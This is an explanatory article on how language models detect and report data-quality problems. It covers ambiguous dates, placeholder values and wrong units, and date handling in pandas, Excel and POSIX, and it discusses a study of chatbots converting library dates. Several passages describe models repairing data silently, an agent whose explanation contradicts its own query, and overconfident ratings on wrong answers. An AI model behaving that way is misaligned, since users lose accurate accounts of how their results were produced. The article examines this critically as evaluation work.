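# Do language models flag problems in the data they analyse?

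## What it means to flag a problem in data

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can analyse data. A user uploads a spreadsheet, asks in plain English for an average or a trend, and gets an answer. Real files often contain data-quality problems, meaning missing, wrong, inconsistent or unclear values that can make an analysis wrong. A careful human analyst who notices one ought to mention it. A language model has to get several separate things right to do the same, and an invented table of five sessions at a physiotherapy clinic shows most of them.

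| Session | Date | Born | Weight (kg) | Start | End | Fee (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2025-03-03 | 1962 | 150 | 09:00 | 09:40 | 55 |
| 2 | 03/04/2025 | 1988 | 181 | 10:00 | 10:30 | 45 |
| 3 | 2025-04-22 | 18 | 52 | 11:00 | 11:50 | 40 |
| 4 | 2025-04-28 | 1971 | 139 | 14:30 | 14:00 | 45 |
| 5 | 2025-04-30 | 1990 | 176 | 15:00 | 15:40 | 9999 |

Session 2 took place on either 3 April or 4 March. Both dates fit between the neighbouring sessions, so the order of the rows does not show which is right, and a program that has to pick one will use its default. The patient in session 3 has the birth year "18", which could mean 1918 or 2018. Session 4 ends half an hour before it starts. The £9,999 in session 5 is almost certainly not a fee. Somebody probably typed it because the booking software required a number.

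The error in the weights is harder to spot. Suppose the clinic's scale shows pounds, and whoever made the spreadsheet wrote "kg" in the header. One patient might well weigh 150 kg, but it would be odd for all four adults to weigh between 139 and 181 kg, at least outside a specialist clinic.

### The kinds of problem

Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues (2026), in *A Catalog of Data Errors*, sort 35 types of problem into missing, incorrect and redundant data. They write M(x) for whatever a stored value x stands for in the real world, and they count a value as semantically ambiguous when M(x) contains more than one possibility, as it does for the date "03/04/2025", which has two. They also note that no systematic method can detect this type, which makes sense because a rule that can reject a date in the wrong format still cannot recover what the receptionist meant.

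The 9999 is a disguised missing value, a placeholder that looks like real data, so a check for empty cells will miss it. The weight column has an incorrect unit in its header, so no single cell stands out from its neighbours. The problem in session 4 is usually called a contradiction, a word that *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026) uses for values in the same record that cannot all be true.

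Different authors use different names for these problems. *RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose error types overlap with these, classifies 9999 under "bad values" and an end time before a start time under "inconsistent logic". The problems also occur in very different kinds of data. *Quality of Descriptive Information on Cultural Heritage Objects* (2026), which collects complaints from specialists in museum and heritage records, lists conflicting dates and units that are missing or inconsistent.

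Bhadauria and colleagues also distinguish data errors from error indicators. A data error is a mismatch between the stored value and the real thing it describes. An error indicator is a pattern that hints at an error, such as an extreme value or a broken rule, and somebody has to judge whether there is one. A start time of 14:30 with an end time of 14:00 breaks a rule for physiotherapy sessions, but in a table of overnight sensor recordings the end time might mean 14:00 the next day. So a model that reports every oddity will also raise false alarms, which are flags on sound data.

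### What the model gets to see

The simplest way to give a language model a table is to paste it into the prompt as text, one line per row. Gu and colleagues call this direct prompting. The model gets the whole table and reasons its way to an answer in a single reply, without running code. Every cell is in the input, so the model has a chance to notice the 9999, but it has to do all the arithmetic in words.

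A code agent analyses data by writing programs. Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *DSGym*, a framework for testing and training such agents. The model writes some reasoning and a piece of Python code, and the surrounding software runs the code on the data file and returns the output as text. The model then either writes more code or submits an answer. The file itself is not in the prompt, so the model receives only what its code prints.

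ChatGPT can work in much the same way. According to OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, it writes and runs Python for some data tasks, in a notebook that keeps its variables from one step to the next. The University of Maine System's *ChatGPT* guide for staff and students adds that ChatGPT reads the first several rows of an uploaded file to learn the column names, data types and general shape, and then writes code to answer the question.

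This lets a model compute over a column it has barely seen. If the clinic's table has 4,000 rows, with real fees averaging £46.25 and the single 9999 in row 3,112, the model might print the first five rows, find ordinary fees, and write one line of code to average the column. The computer uses all 4,000 values and returns £48.74, which looks like a reasonable fee. The placeholder has changed the answer without entering the model's input.

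*Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) reproduces the opening code that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote for one dataset. The code prints the first rows and a statistical summary, and counts empty cells and negative numbers. On the clinic's file, a summary like that would show a maximum fee of 9999, but both counts would be zero. The impossible session length becomes negative only after a subtraction, so the code would have to compare two columns to expose it. To find the wrong unit, the model would have to know roughly how much people weigh.

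Code that runs without an error is weak evidence that the data was handled correctly. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a task with three scientific data files that had no header row. The standard reading command treated the first row of measurements as column names, and joining the files then produced a table 260 times too large, but Python raised no error.

(Some tests mix the two arrangements. Gu and colleagues put the full table in the prompt even for their code agents, and load a copy into Python as well. A model in that position has a better chance of noticing a stray value than a chatbot that has previewed a few rows, so a score from such a test may flatter the everyday tool.)

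### Noticing, judging, handling, reporting

Even if the faulty value reaches the model, the model still has to notice it, judge whether it affects the question, handle it, and report it to the user.

Judging comes in because data quality depends on use. An unclear birth year does no harm to an average fee. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, give this a compact form. Let E be the set of cells that contain an error, and D(Q) the set of cells whose values can affect the answer to a question Q. The critical cells are the overlap:

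C = E ∩ D(Q)

If the user asks for the average session length, D(Q) consists of the start and end times, and the only critical cells are in session 4. If the user asks how many sessions took place in April, everything turns on the date in session 2. (Strictly speaking, that date may not be an error at all, since the receptionist may have typed exactly what she meant. It can still change the answer.)

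Zhang and colleagues' rule is to correct a faulty value if the table supports a reliable correction, and otherwise to drop the row. In session 4, somebody may have swapped the two times or mistyped one of them. We can't tell which from the table, so under this rule we drop the session.

The rule works less well for the ambiguous date. Dropping session 2 from a count of April sessions amounts to deciding that it took place in March. The count could be three or four, and only the clinic can narrow it down. *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization* (2026) allows for this situation by letting a reviewer in its chain of cooperating agents mark a repair as needing knowledge that the dataset does not contain.

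Problems can also depend on each other. The weight of 52 in session 3 would suit a very old patient born in 1918 if it were in kilograms, but 52 pounds is about 24 kg, which suits a seven-year-old born in 2018. A model that misses the unit error may therefore conclude that the patient was born in 1918, because the weight seems to support it.

A model can do well at any of these steps and fail at the next:

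- Asked for the number of April sessions, it notices the 9999 and deletes the whole of session 5. The fee had no bearing on the question, and the count is now one too low.
- Asked for the average session length, it sees that session 4 is impossible and that this matters, then replaces the negative length with zero. The average comes out at 32 minutes, a figure that no sensible reading of the table supports.
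- It drops session 4, correctly computes 40 minutes from the other four, and never mentions the missing session.

A model can also fail at one step and still complete a later one. It may tell the user that session 4 looks wrong and still include it in the average. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives a business example of the same mismatch, in which an agent explains that trial accounts are excluded from the figures, but its database query includes them. Such a report is arguably worse than none, because it gives the user a reason to stop checking.

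### Flags and silence

A model flags a data-quality problem when it tells the user what the problem is. The best flags also explain how the model handled it. For example, a model asked for the average session length might answer: "The average is 40 minutes. Session 4 is recorded as starting at 14:30 and ending at 14:00, so I left it out. If the two times were swapped, the average is 38 minutes."

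Silent acceptance means using a faulty or unclear value as it stands, without telling the user. Here the model would answer, "The average session lasted 26 minutes," which is the mean of the five rows when one of them is counted as minus thirty.

Silent repair means changing, reinterpreting or dropping a value without telling the user. The model would answer, "The average session lasted 40 minutes." The figure is the same as in the flagged answer, but the user does not learn that it was calculated from four sessions, or that 38 minutes would also be a defensible answer.

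A general reminder to check the data for errors is not a flag, because it names no problem. *MUSE* (2026), which presents a system that monitors AI data analysis and warns its users, sets a useful standard: each warning should be a short sentence that names both the risk and the evidence for it. A question can also be a flag. In *PrepBench* (2026), a benchmark for data preparation, an agent may ask the user for clarification before it writes any code, and "Is 03/04/2025 in March or April?" names the problem. A comment inside the code is not a flag. OpenAI advises users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before they rely on a result, and a user who does so may discover a silent repair, but the model still has not told them about it.

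### Why a correct number is not a flag

A correct answer doesn't show that the model detected the problem. The model may have fixed the problem without saying so, as in the silent repair above, or it may have detected nothing. Suppose a model is asked for the median fee, the middle value when all the fees are in order. With the 9999 included, the fees are 40, 45, 45, 55 and 9999, and the median is £45. Without the 9999, the median is still £45, so the model could give the correct answer without detecting that a fee was missing. The ambiguous date can also be read correctly by luck, if a program's default happens to match what the receptionist meant.

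Silent acceptance therefore differs from what *Fail Loudly* (2026) calls a silent error, a plausible but wrong output with no sign of failure. The £45 median is correct, so giving it without a warning is silent acceptance but not a silent error. The danger is that a user who has seen no warning may then ask for the mean of those five fees, which is £2,036.80.

A model can also report a problem clearly and still be marked wrong. It might swap the times in session 4, report 38 minutes, and explain what it did, but a test that expects 40 would mark this wrong. Gu and colleagues score only the final answer, so their benchmark would give full marks to a model that answered 40 without mentioning the problem, and none to this one. That is a fair way to measure how a model handles a problem, but it cannot measure whether the model reports it.

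Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different steps. Arithmetic on misread dates and cases of silent data damage can show how much harm an unnoticed problem does. Tests in which a model is told to look for errors measure noticing under favourable conditions. Researchers can also plant errors in sound data, where they know the right answer, to measure whether the model still gets it. Only a record of what the model told the user, as in a trial on library records or a demonstration on an ordinary tool, can show whether it flagged a problem. Studies of human analysts provide a standard of care against which to compare the model.

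## How an ambiguous date changes a result

A date like 03/04/2025 is ambiguous because either of its first two numbers could be the month. Each month has 12 days numbered 12 or lower, so this is true of 144 of the 365 dates in an ordinary year. Swapping the day and month leaves 12 of these unchanged because the two numbers are the same, as in 05/05 for 5 May. The other 132, or 36% of the year, become a different date.

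The remaining 221 dates have a day above 12, and one of them is enough to settle the order for a whole column, provided the column uses a single order. A column that contains 28/04/2025 must be day first, so 03/04/2025 in the next row is 3 April. If dates fall evenly across the year, the chance that a column of n dates contains no day above 12 is

(144/365)^n

The chance that randomly chosen dates can all be read in either order is 6% for three dates, about 1% for five, and less than 0.01% for ten. So a model with a long column of dates can usually work out the order by looking past the first few rows, and rarely needs to ask the user.

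Real columns can break both assumptions. If a landlord dates every invoice on the first of the month, the column will never contain a day above 12. A program that reads the month first will then place a year of invoices (01/01, 01/02, 01/03 and so on) on twelve consecutive days in January. Mixed formats are worse, because an unambiguous date in one row doesn't show how to read the dates in other rows. In the clinic's table, every session date except the second is in year-month-day order, so the other four don't show whether 03/04/2025 means 3 April or 4 March.

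### Three orders that each took a week

Take a shop with three orders. A clerk wrote all the dates day first, and each order took seven days from purchase to delivery.

| Order | Placed | Delivered | Days, read day first | Month first, with fallback | Month first, impossible cells missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 03/04/2025 | 10/04/2025 | 7 | 214 | 214 |
| B | 28/04/2025 | 05/05/2025 | 7 | 7 | missing |
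| C | 25/03/2025 | 01/04/2025 | 7 | −80 | missing |
| Mean | | | 7 | 47 | 214 |

The fifth column shows the result when a program reads each cell month first, but falls back to day first if the month would be impossible. Order A runs from 4 March to 4 October. Order B is still correct, because 28 can't be a month and 05/05 is the same either way. For order C, the program correctly reads the purchase date as 25 March but reads the delivery date as 4 January, which puts delivery 80 days before purchase. The mean delivery time is 47 days.

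In the last column, the program also reads the month first but replaces impossible dates with missing values. Orders B and C lose their purchase dates, so the program can't calculate intervals for them. The mean is 214 days, based on order A alone.

A model should flag the negative interval, since goods can't arrive before the customer orders them. It should also flag the lost rows, because a mean "over three orders" that was calculated from only one of them needs a comment even if the figure happens to be right. A third sign, which is easier to miss, is that the misread dates (4 March, 4 October and 4 January) all fall on the fourth, because their real month was April.

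If a model deletes order C as an obvious error and averages the other two, it gets 110.5 days, which is further from the truth than 47.

### The same mistake over a whole year

Three rows may not be representative, so suppose the shop takes one order every day of 2025 and delivers each one seven days later. With the fallback rule, 41% of the intervals are correct, 31% are negative, and 28% are positive but too long. A random sample of ten of these orders has a less than 3% chance of containing no negative interval, so a model that checks for negative intervals will nearly always find that something is wrong.

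A model that checks only the mean will miss the misread dates, because the mean is still exactly seven days. The program reads 3 April as 4 March and 4 March as 3 April, so over a full year the errors cancel, even though 59% of the individual intervals are wrong. If the model deletes the negative intervals without saying so, the errors no longer cancel and the mean rises to 69 days, which is far less accurate than if it had silently left the data alone.

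If the program instead treats impossible dates as missing, only 60 of the 365 orders keep both dates. These are the orders placed on the first five days of each month, and the program reads all of them as taking seven months. The mean delivery time is 213 days with almost no variation, which might look like a very slow but very consistent delivery service. The only sign of the error in the output is that 84% of the rows are gone.

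### What pandas does

The software and its settings determine which of these results the user gets. Code agents usually write Python, and the standard Python library for tables is pandas. Its `to_datetime` function converts text into dates.

Older versions of pandas could switch date formats partway down a column. *PDEP-4* (Gorelli, 2022), a design proposal adopted for pandas 2.0, gives an example with two dates, 12-01-2000 and 13-01-2000. The intended dates were almost certainly 12 and 13 January, but pandas returned 1 December and 13 January, with no warning or error. According to a discussion on GitHub, this behaviour came from dateutil, the date parser that pandas relied on. Even when told to read the day first, dateutil reads 1/13/2012 as 13 January, because there is no thirteenth month.

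Since version 2.0, pandas has inferred the date format from the first non-empty cell and applied it to the rest of the column. On the shop's purchase dates, it infers a month-first format from 03/04/2025 and stops with an error at 28/04/2025. This is an improvement, because the default settings can no longer produce the mean of 47.

The delivery dates, 10/04, 05/05 and 01/04, are all possible month-first dates. (With only three dates in the column, this is the 6% case from above.) pandas converts them to 4 October, 5 May and 4 January without an error. If a code agent sees the error on the purchase dates and corrects only that column by adding `dayfirst=True`, the intervals become 184, 7 and −80 days, with a mean of 37. This answer is still wrong, although the agent responded sensibly to the only error message it received.

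The order of the rows also affects the result. If the file began with order B, pandas would infer from 28/04/2025 that the day comes first, and print a warning that this differs from its month-first default. It would read all the purchase dates correctly. It would still misread the delivery dates, because that column would begin with 05/05/2025, which fits the default.

A user, or a model writing code for one, can also switch the strictness off with the pandas `errors` setting. The current documentation lists two values. The default, `raise`, stops with an error at a cell that pandas can't parse, while `coerce` turns the cell into a missing value. pandas leaves missing values out of an average by default, so `coerce` produces the 214-day mean with no message. The pandas 2 documentation also listed `ignore`, which returned the input unchanged.

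Another setting, `format='mixed'`, makes pandas infer the format of each cell separately, which again gives a mean of 47. The developers call this option "risky" in the documentation and recommend combining it with `dayfirst`. That would give the right answer for the shop, where every date is day first. It would not work for a column in which two offices have used different orders, because no single value of `dayfirst` is right for both.

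pandas gives a warning, and not an error, when it can't guess any format from the first cell. Gorelli's example is 00:12:13, a time with no date, to which pandas would add the current day. After the warning, pandas reads each cell on its own, so an odd value at the top of a column can undo the protection that version 2.0 introduced.

pandas has not applied the stricter rule to some other ways of creating a date column. In *BUG*, a report to the developers about version 2.2.3, cgflex (2025) converted six day-first dates with the general-purpose command `astype`, and pandas silently swapped the day and month in three of them. The user had assumed that pandas would choose one order for the whole column, not one for each row, and lost a morning to the problem. A separate report by MarcoGorelli, also titled *BUG*, shows the same fault when someone assigns text dates to an existing date column.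 In that example, 12/01/2020 becomes 1 December and 13/01/2020 becomes 13 January.

An error in reading a file can be even harder to notice. According to the documentation for the file-reading command `read_csv`, quoted on the question-and-answer page *pandas isn't recognising my datetime column*, pandas may return a whole column as text if one value in it can't be parsed. Text sorts alphabetically, so the latest of the shop's three delivery dates would then be 10/04/2025 instead of 5 May.

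The pandas developers are still finding cases of this kind. According to *What's new in 3.1.0* (2026), the October release fixes a bug in which `to_datetime` ignored the `dayfirst` setting if the user had also specified a unit. Earlier versions also discarded the "PM" in the duration "3:25:00 PM" and read it as three hours and 25 minutes, whereas version 3.1.0 raises an error.

These errors and warnings go to the model, and the user may never see them, so they don't count as flags. An error at 28/04/2025 is a good reason for the model to tell the user about the date order, but the model may instead add `errors='coerce'` to suppress the error and carry on.

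### Excel and POSIX

Excel takes the order of day and month from the computer's regional settings, so a text file with day-first dates can open correctly in London and wrongly in New York. With American settings, Excel converts 03/04/2025 to 4 March instead of 3 April. 28/04/2025 isn't a valid date in that order, so Excel leaves it as text without showing an error.

The trouble may surface later. If a formula subtracts the shop's purchase dates from its delivery dates, Excel returns 214 for order A and the error `#VALUE!` for the other two. But functions such as AVERAGE and MIN skip text in a range, so a user who asks for the earliest purchase date gets 4 March with no error. There is one visible clue, which is that Excel by default aligns dates to the right of a cell and text to the left. A column with dates on both sides has probably gone through the wrong regional settings. (Excel's readiness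 to see dates has also damaged genetics data, by converting gene names such as SEPT2.)

Once somebody saves the file as a workbook, Excel stores 4 March as a date value rather than text. A model that receives the workbook can't see the original ambiguous text, although the cells Excel didn't convert may still reveal the problem.

In POSIX, the standard for Unix-like operating systems, the programmer must give the function `strptime` a date format, such as day/month/year. The function returns a null pointer if the text doesn't fit, but the program has to check for it to detect the problem. `strptime` also accepts any day from 1 to 31 and isn't required to check that the month is long enough. The companion function `mktime` adjusts impossible dates instead of rejecting them, so a program that uses both can silently turn 31 April into 1 May. pandas would raise an error for 31 April, and Excel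 would leave it as text.

| Software and setting | What happens to a date that doesn't fit | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| pandas, default | Conversion stops | Error |
| pandas, no format guessed from the first cell | pandas reads every cell separately | Warning |
| pandas, `errors='coerce'` | It becomes a missing value | None |
| pandas, `format='mixed'` | pandas tries the other order | None |
| Excel | It stays as text | None, until a formula needs a date |
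| POSIX `strptime` | The function returns a null pointer | None, unless the program checks |

A two-digit year also leaves the century ambiguous. POSIX assigns 69–99 to the 1900s and 00–68 to the 2000s. Excel's long-standing default assigns 30–99 to the 1900s, though users can change this in Windows. The two rules give different centuries for 39 of the 100 possible values, those from 30 to 68. For example, a patient's birth year of "35" becomes 1935 under Excel's default and 2035, a year still in the future, under POSIX.

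dateutil uses a moving window and picks the century that puts the year within about fifty years of the present. This means that the same program can read the same file differently a year later. None of the three rules produces an error or a warning when it picks a century, although Excel's background checks can mark a two-digit year in a cell that holds text.

When a date has a two-digit year, it may also be unclear which number is the year. In the pandas documentation, 10/11/12 becomes 10 November 2012 with the day-first setting and 12 November 2010 with the year-first setting. The month-first default would make it 11 October 2012.

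### Writing down what is not known

All of these tools have to produce one complete date, so they fill in whatever is missing. If a format contains only a day, pandas supplies January 1900. If it contains only a year, pandas supplies 1 January, so everyone in a column of birth years is given that birthday.

The Extended Date/Time Format (EDTF) lets cataloguers record how much is known about a date. The Library of Congress developed it, and it has been part of the international date standard, ISO 8601, since 2019. Archives and libraries need it because many of their objects have dates like "about 1912" or "the 1850s". Researchers asked chatbots to apply this format to real library dates.

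| EDTF value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1935? | Uncertain: probably 1935 |
| 1912~ | Approximate: about 1912 |
| 1912% | Both uncertain and approximate |
| 185X | Some year from 1850 to 1859 |
| 2025-04-XX | An unknown day in April 2025 |
| 1854/1855 | A period from 1854 to 1855 |
| [2025-03-04,2025-04-03] | One of these two dates |
| {1697,1830} | Both of these years |

EDTF has three levels. Level 0 covers complete dates, dates that stop at the month or year, and simple periods. Level 1 adds the marks for uncertain and approximate dates, and an X for an unknown final digit. Level 2 adds the sets in brackets and marks that apply to only part of a date. In 2025-?04-03, for example, only the month is in doubt.

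When nobody can clarify an entry of 03/04/2025, the clinic's receptionist can use the square brackets to record both possible dates, as [2025-03-04,2025-04-03]. A birth year of "18" can likewise become [1918,2018]. A question mark would be less useful, because 2025-04-03? records some doubt about 3 April but doesn't show that the alternative is 4 March.

Keeping both readings of a date makes the answer uncertain too. Suppose order A were the shop's only record. Its purchase date could be 3 April or 4 March, and its delivery date could be 10 April or 4 October, which gives possible delivery times of 7, 37, 184 and 214 days. We can't exclude any of these by requiring delivery to come after purchase, because all four are positive. If we assume that the clerk used the same date order in both cells, only 7 and 214 remain. A shop owner would know at once which was right, and a model could make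 a good guess.

EDTF also can't recover information that someone has already thrown away. If a program has stored 4 March as an ordinary date, converting it to EDTF gives 2025-03-04, with nothing to show that the date was uncertain.

### A wrong unit

A misread date can be easier to detect than a wrong unit, because it leaves signs such as a negative interval, a missing value, or a suspicious run of dates on the fourth of the month, while a wrong unit may leave no sign in the column.

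Computers often store a time as a number counted from a fixed starting point, which in pandas is the start of 1970 by default. The number does not include its unit. In the pandas documentation, 1490195805 is 15:16 on 22 March 2017 if the unit is seconds. If the user specifies milliseconds, pandas converts the same number to a time on 18 January 1970. Both dates are valid, so pandas raises no error in either case, though a person who glanced at a sales report dated January 1970 would probably notice the problem.

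Dates can also be counted from the wrong starting point, and this error is harder to notice. Excel workbooks count days from one of two dates, 1,462 days apart, a legacy of early Macintosh computers. If someone copies the bare numbers from one kind of workbook into the other, every date moves by four years and a day. The intervals between dates remain correct, so a check for negative delivery times would not detect the shift.

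Pandas itself has used the wrong time unit when calculating the standard deviation of certain date columns, a bug fixed in version 3.1.0. It treated days as seconds, so a standard deviation of seven days came out as seven seconds. For another type of column, it treated milliseconds as seconds, which made the result a thousand times too large.

In those cases the software had the correct unit stored somewhere. Suppose instead that the shop's spreadsheet has a column headed "Processing time (hours)", but the clerk has been entering days. The three orders show 7, 7 and 7. Using the unit in the header, pandas converts each value to seven hours, so the mean is also seven hours. Every value is a valid number, no row disappears, and seven hours is a reasonable time to process an order. A parser uses only the number and the unit it has to apply, so it can't detect the mistake. To find it, a person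 or a model would have to compare the column with the purchase and delivery dates, which are 168 hours apart, or ask the clerk.

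## How chatbots handled one hundred dates from library records

Library catalogues contain many awkward dates because generations of cataloguers typed them under different rules. In *Help or hype?*, Klose and Goldstein (2026) gave 100 of these dates to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and compared the results with EDTF, a format that lets cataloguers record doubt about a date. The paper, published in the proceedings of the 2026 Dublin Core conference on metadata, includes many of the chatbots' individual answers, which show whether a model offered two readings of a date or picked one.

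### The sample and the prompt

The dates came from the Digital Public Library of America (DPLA), which combines more than 50 million records from institutions across the United States. Klose and Goldstein had already studied DPLA dates with a third author in *It's About Time*, which found that more of the dates matched EDTF than in 2015. Still, only 15 of the 100 dates in the new sample were valid EDTF.

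To cover a range of formats, the researchers took the DPLA's data from March 2025 and reduced each date to a pattern by replacing month names with a generic word and numbers with nines. For example, "February 16, 2026" became "Month 9, 9999". They then picked one date at random from each of the 100 most common patterns.

Each pattern counts once in the results, however many records use it, so a score of 85% doesn't mean that a model would convert 85% of DPLA records correctly. The share of records may well be higher, because the plainest formats are probably both common and easy. Each pattern is also represented by only one date. If the draw had produced 10/25/2007 instead of 10/05/2007, there would have been no ambiguity to notice.

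The researchers told each chatbot that it was an expert library cataloguer and asked it to validate the dates against EDTF, put the output in a column, and add a second column rating its confidence from 1 to 5. They didn't ask for comments, but the chatbots often added notes, sometimes in the same cell as the date. The researchers kept the notes but made a cleaned copy of the results for their analysis.

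The first tests used the free versions of ChatGPT 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. ChatGPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested when they came out.

Klose and Goldstein produced the reference answers by converting the dates by hand, looking up the original records where necessary. They left eight dates out of the scoring because they were ambiguous or lacked context. If another date had several acceptable conversions, any one of them counted as correct. A model that gave both readings of a date would therefore score no better than one that guessed, so the evidence on whether models flagged ambiguities is in their individual answers, not the accuracy scores.

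### Dates with two readings

The date 10/05/2007 could mean 10 May or 5 October. The other dates in the list can't show which is meant, because they came from unrelated records.

| Model | Answer for 10/05/2007 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 10 May | 3 |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 5 October | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one test | Either | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, another test | 5 October | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 October | 3 to 4 |
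| Gemini 3 Pro | Either | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Either | 5 |

Both Gemini Pro models flagged the ambiguity by giving both readings, and Claude did so in one of its two tests. They wrote "or" between the readings instead of using EDTF's square brackets, but a cataloguer would understand "or" just as well.

The single dates are harder to judge. A user who sees a rating of 3 can tell that something is in doubt, but not that the month and day might be the wrong way round. Klose and Goldstein write that the models typically explained their reasoning for at least some results, so in some of these cases the models may have mentioned the possible swap in a note.

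The confidence ratings also seem to measure different things. Gemini 3 Pro's 5 is reasonable as a rating of whether the date is one of two, whereas ChatGPT 5.3 was rating its guess between them. A user who sorted the answers by confidence would put Gemini's answer among those that need no attention, even though somebody still has to choose a month.

Another record read "Transcribed d/m/y: 4/6/35". Every model correctly used the label to get 4 June. They also all chose 1935, which is a sensible guess, though 1835 is possible too. Several chatbots mentioned the assumption in their notes. Their confidence ranged from 2 for ChatGPT 4.1 to 5 for both Gemini Pro models.

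The ratings differed for a very similar record, "Transcribed d/m/y: 10/5/36". Claude rated its answer 3 for the 1935 date and 4 for the 1936 date, while Gemini 3 Flash rated its answers 4 and 3. In earlier tests on the 1936 date, Claude's rating was 3 and Gemini's was 4. Both records have the same problem, so a one-point difference may mean very little.

### A copyright date that became approximate

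The models did worst on "[c1912]". In the Anglo-American Cataloguing Rules, a "c" before a year means copyright, and square brackets mean the cataloguer inferred the date or found it outside the item. But some cataloguers also use "c" for circa, so a careful answer would mention both meanings.

Every model interpreted the "c" in the date as "circa", and none gave "copyright" as a possible meaning. Most wrote 1912~ (about 1912), and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 1912%, which marks the year as uncertain as well as approximate. The copyright year was exact, but the models rated their answers 4 or 5.

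The models gave 10/05/2007 lower confidence ratings or offered two dates for it. They probably recognised the two date orders but missed the second meaning of "c" in "[c1912]". If so, a confidence rating can reflect only the ambiguities that a model has detected, and a user who rechecked the dates with low ratings would miss "[c1912]".

### Fragments and stray brackets

Some of the dates had lost characters before they reached the chatbots. The date in one record was just "18". Klose and Goldstein traced values like this to their sources and found a serial whose original record had "18--", meaning some year in the 1800s. The hyphens had disappeared on the way to the DPLA. Other records, from the Smithsonian Institution, had a collection date of only two or three digits.

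ChatGPT 5.3 and Claude both converted "18" to 18XX, which fits the serial, with ratings of 2 and 4. Gemini 3 Flash gave 0018, the year AD 18, with a rating of 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro left it as 18 and rated that 4. (These are the answers in the final paper. The August proof has 18 for Gemini 3 Flash and "N/A" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it would be unwise to conclude much about either model from this one date.)

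All the models converted "299" to 0299, the year AD 299. ChatGPT 5.3 rated this 2, Claude rated it 4, and both Gemini models rated it 5. The models could be right, since the researchers found some genuine dates before the year 1000. But a three-digit year in a library record may also be a four-digit year with a digit missing, and it is impossible to tell which from the value alone. Klose and Goldstein concluded that a person would have to review these records one by one.

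The models could represent a missing date when the record used words such as "undated". ChatGPT returned "unknown", Claude and Gemini 3 Flash returned XXXX, and the Gemini Pro models recommended removing the value.

Two other dates, "1852]" and "1819?]", had a closing bracket but no opening one, probably because of a mistake in transferring the records. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and both ChatGPT models removed the bracket. The researchers accepted this because it produces valid EDTF, but it loses information, since the bracket suggests that a cataloguer inferred the year. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned "1852?", which the researchers counted as an error, although the question mark preserves some of the doubt about the year.

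Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled these two dates differently in two tests. In the first, it added the missing opening bracket and gave its answers a fairly high rating of 4. In a later test, it declined to normalise either date, called the values "malformed", and gave a rating of 1. This is the clearest flag in the study, and the low rating would send the user back to the original record. But we can't conclude that the model generally handles broken dates this way, because it had earlier repaired them, perhaps without saying so.

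ChatGPT also damaged some dates that were already valid. It changed [2011-06-24..2011-06-25], which means either one day or the other, to 2011-06-24/2011-06-25, a period covering both days. A check for valid EDTF would accept the new value, although its meaning has changed.

### Did confidence track accuracy?

The paper gives overall scores for four models. They are based on 92 dates, so the percentages can be turned back into counts.

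| Model | Correct, out of 92 | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 76 | 82.6% | 4.72 | 4.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 | 81.5% | 4.76 | 3.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77 | 83.7% | 4.84 | 4.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79 | 85.9% | 4.99 | 4.92 |

Only four dates separate the best model from the worst, which is too few to rank them.

All four models were less confident on average when they were wrong. The difference was only about a tenth of a point for the two Gemini models, but it was 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.88 for Claude. Klose and Goldstein call the confidence ratings "deceptive" and write that they did not correlate with accuracy, which is too strong as a general statement.

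Suppose a librarian uses the ratings to find errors by rechecking every answer rated below 5. If the ratings are whole numbers, the average for Gemini 3.1 Pro means that 12 of its 13 wrong answers were rated 5, so she would find only one. She would find at most 4 of Gemini 3 Flash's 15 errors and at most 11 of ChatGPT's 16. She would find at least 5 of Claude's 17 errors, and possibly all of them.

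Claude's lower average rating may be largely due to the two bracket dates it declined to convert, both of which it rated 1. If those were scored as wrong answers, its other 15 errors had an average rating of 4.27, about the same as ChatGPT's. In that case, the word "malformed" would be more useful to the librarian than the rating next to it.

So the paper's practical warning is sound, even though its description of the table isn't quite right. A low rating is a good reason to check a date, but researchers shouldn't skip checking a date just because its rating is high.

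### How far the results reach

One person ran all the tests, from one location in the United States and at irregular intervals. The models' answers sometimes changed between tests, so some of the differences between models may be due to when each was tested. The location may also have made month-first readings more likely. The reference answers depend on the researchers' interpretation of EDTF, which they describe as complicated and incomplete.

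The task also made problems unusually easy to notice, because the models received only dates and had to validate them and consider their confidence in each one. Someone who uploads a spreadsheet and asks for the average delivery time doesn't isolate the dates or ask for these checks. The Gemini Pro models could recognise both readings of 10/05/2007 when asked about it, but they might not mention the ambiguity while calculating an average.

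The task was also harder than ordinary work because the chatbots saw each date without the rest of its record. A title or a publisher's name might have settled several of these cases. The researchers often changed their minds about a date after looking at its source.

### When the date is one field among many

In a broader trial at the Bodleian Libraries in Oxford, Arana-Catania and Jefferies (2026, *Characterising AI Models for Cataloguing*) asked five models to write complete catalogue records from scanned pages of 87 early European dissertations. The models were GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The trial used 12 versions of the prompt and produced 5,220 records.

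The first dissertation the researchers processed was a law thesis by Francois Fagel. They gave GPT-4.1 the same title page and basic instructions three times, changing only the requested output format. It gave the correct year, 1759, in two formats, but in a library format called BIBFRAME it gave 1770, with no mark of doubt in the date field. The researchers call this "date blindness" and attribute it to the change of format. But they ran each format only once, so the year might also have changed if they had repeated the same request.

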